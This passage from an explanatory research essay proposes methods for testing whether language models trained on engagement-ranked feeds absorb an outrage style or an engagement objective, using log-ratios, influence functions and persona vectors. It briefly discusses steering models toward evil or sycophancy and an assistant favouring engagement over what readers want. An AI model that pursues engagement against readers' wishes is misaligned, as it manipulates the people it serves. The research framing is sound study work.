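Z is the same for every text, so it cancels when we compare two texts. Both probabilities are easy to calculate, because a language model assigns a probability to each token, and the logarithms of these probabilities sum to the log probability of the text. Researchers can use this formula without knowing anything about the ranker.

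In the earlier example, outraged posts had twice the weight of calm ones, and selection raised their share from 20% to 33.3%. The log-ratio is log(0.333/0.2) = 0.51 for outraged posts and log(0.667/0.8) = −0.18 for calm ones. The difference is 0.69, and e^0.69 is about 2, the original weight.

This works only if the second corpus really came from choosing among a very large number of texts. Ferbach and colleagues give exact formulas for weaker selection and for mixtures with unselected text. Applying the log-ratio to one round of each case gives the following results:

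| How the second corpus arose | Outraged share | Recovered weight (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection from many posts | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| Choices between two posts | 25.3% | 1.36 |
| Selection from many posts, for a tenth of the corpus | 21.3% | 1.08 |

The log-ratio underestimates people's preferences in the last two cases, although it correctly measures how much the corpus changed. With mixed data, it also hides strong dislikes. If nine tenths of the corpus is unselected, even the text people hate most will remain at least 0.9 times as common as before.

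If writers adapt by inventing a new kind of post, the first model gives it almost no probability, so the log-ratio becomes enormous even if readers are indifferent to the post. Training noise also means that two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds give slightly different probabilities, and these differences add up over a long text. Researchers should therefore use many pairs of texts with the same content and similar length, one calm and one angry, and compare the result with the variation between seeds.

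Researchers can compute a log-ratio, r, for any two models, even if selection didn't cause the difference between them. For example, comparing talkie with its twin would give a high "reward" to texts about television. To link r to a ranker, researchers could test whether r rises with a post's lift among posts that outside raters found equally appealing. If r depended only on appeal, the ranker would have added nothing beyond what readers like.

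For an assistant, they would calculate r for different answers to the same prompt. Z can differ between prompts, so r values from a question about compost and a political thread aren't directly comparable.

### Tracing behaviour back to training posts

Data attribution works in the opposite direction. It starts from something a model writes and estimates which training examples made it more likely. The classic method, influence functions, estimates how the model's error on a test text would change if one training example counted slightly more:

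influence = g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(training example)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how much the model's error on a text would change with each parameter. H describes how the training error curves around the model's current parameters, and calculating its inverse is impractical for a large model. A common shortcut is to leave out H and multiply the two gradients together. Two texts then count as related if training on one would also reduce the model's error on the other.

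Even the shortcut requires a lot of storage. Ran and colleagues estimate that storing the gradients of 10,000 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 140 terabytes. Their method, RISE, uses only the output layer and compresses what it stores, which let them apply it to a model with 32 billion parameters.

Attribution can easily find the wrong kind of similarity. In one example with a test sentence about a cat sleeping on a blanket, the part of RISE that relies on shared words ranked an advertisement for blankets above "Feline dozing on coverlet". The part that compares meanings reversed the order. Likewise, a search for the posts behind an outraged answer about compost might return calm posts about compost instead of outraged posts about referees.

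*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) addresses this by tracing a general trait, rather than a single test sentence, back to training data. It represents the trait as a direction inside the model. On benchmarks of broad misbehaviour after narrow training, and on real post-training data, the method performed about as well as classic influence functions. Simpler approximations of it were more than ten times faster.

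In the two-by-two experiment, researchers could use attribution to check whether promoted posts influence the model's outrage more than equally appealing posts that the ranker didn't promote. They should then test the estimates by removing the most influential posts and retraining the model. Attribution only estimates the effect of removing existing posts, so it doesn't measure how their authors would have written differently under a chronological feed.

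### Measuring traits inside a model

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* explains how to find one in a model that has only been pretrained:

1. Write one description of a character with the trait and one of a character without it.
2. Have the model continue a set of situations involving each character.
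3. Use another language model to score the results, and keep those that are coherent and clearly show the intended character.
4. Average the model's internal activity at one layer over each group, and subtract one average from the other.

Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait. In one test on Olmo 3, this raised the average score for "evil" from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. Subtracting a vector suppresses the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

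The Olmo 3 study covered evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, but not outrage. Instruction tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, while the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors weakened only during preference training. Measuring outrage only in the finished assistant could therefore miss a tendency that was present earlier in training.

Finding an outrage vector in a model wouldn't implicate a ranker. Any model that can write an angry character probably has one, and talkie may too. The useful measurement is how far a model leans in that direction when nobody asks for outrage:

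shift = (average activity of ranked model − average activity of chronological model) · v / |v|

Here v is the outrage vector from the base model that both models started from, and both answer the same neutral prompts. The examples used to find v should include anger about trivial things like parking and late parcels, or v may partly represent politics. If the shift is positive, subtracting it from the ranked model should make its writing calmer. If the writing doesn't get calmer, v probably doesn't measure outrage.

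### What would count as an imported objective?

All of this could show that ranked text makes a model write more angrily, which is a change of style. An objective would show in how the model's choices change with the audience. Suppose a model chooses between an outraged and a calm version of a notice, after reading a description of who will see it:

| How often the model picks outrage (invented) | Readers who reply to outrage | Readers who reply to calm posts |
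|---|---|---|
| Trained on chronological text | 30% | 30% |
| Trained on ranked text, style only | 40% | 40% |
| Trained on ranked text, engagement objective | 60% | 20% |

Both models trained on ranked text pick outrage 40% of the time on average, so a test that ignored the audience couldn't distinguish them.

Adapting to readers is also part of writing well, however. A helpful assistant should write differently for people who enjoy different things. The test therefore needs readers whose reactions and wishes conflict, such as people who reply to angry posts but say they would rather not see them. For each pair of versions A and B, researchers could fit

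log odds of choosing A = a × (difference in expected engagement) + b × (difference in what readers say they want) + c × (difference in outrage)

The style hypothesis predicts that *c* will be higher in the model trained on ranked text than in the model trained on chronological text, and that *a* will be the same in both. The objective hypothesis predicts that *a* will be higher in the model trained on ranked text. The comparison matters because any assistant may have learned to favor engagement to some degree from marketing advice or post-training.

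The prompt should not ask for engagement or tell the model to play an influencer, since a good imitator would then seek replies as part of the role. The model should also stop seeking replies if the prompt mentions that they no longer affect ranking on the platform. The effect should also appear outside social media, such as in a gardening club newsletter.

A higher *a* could still reflect a general taste for popularity. To connect it with a particular ranker, researchers could estimate separate weights for likes and replies. X's revised 2023 formula, for example, gave replies far more weight than likes. If a model trained on text selected by that formula has learned the ranker's objective and not just its audience's taste, it should give replies more weight than a model trained on text selected mainly for likes.

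Researchers should fix the thresholds before training. They might require a higher value of *a* in every base model, with a 95% confidence interval across training runs that excludes zero. They should also decide what size of effect is too small to matter. If they set that limit at 2 percentage points on the headline test, an interval from −1 to 1 would be good evidence that ranking makes no important difference to the headlines a model recommends. An interval from −5 to 6 would mean the experiment needed more runs.
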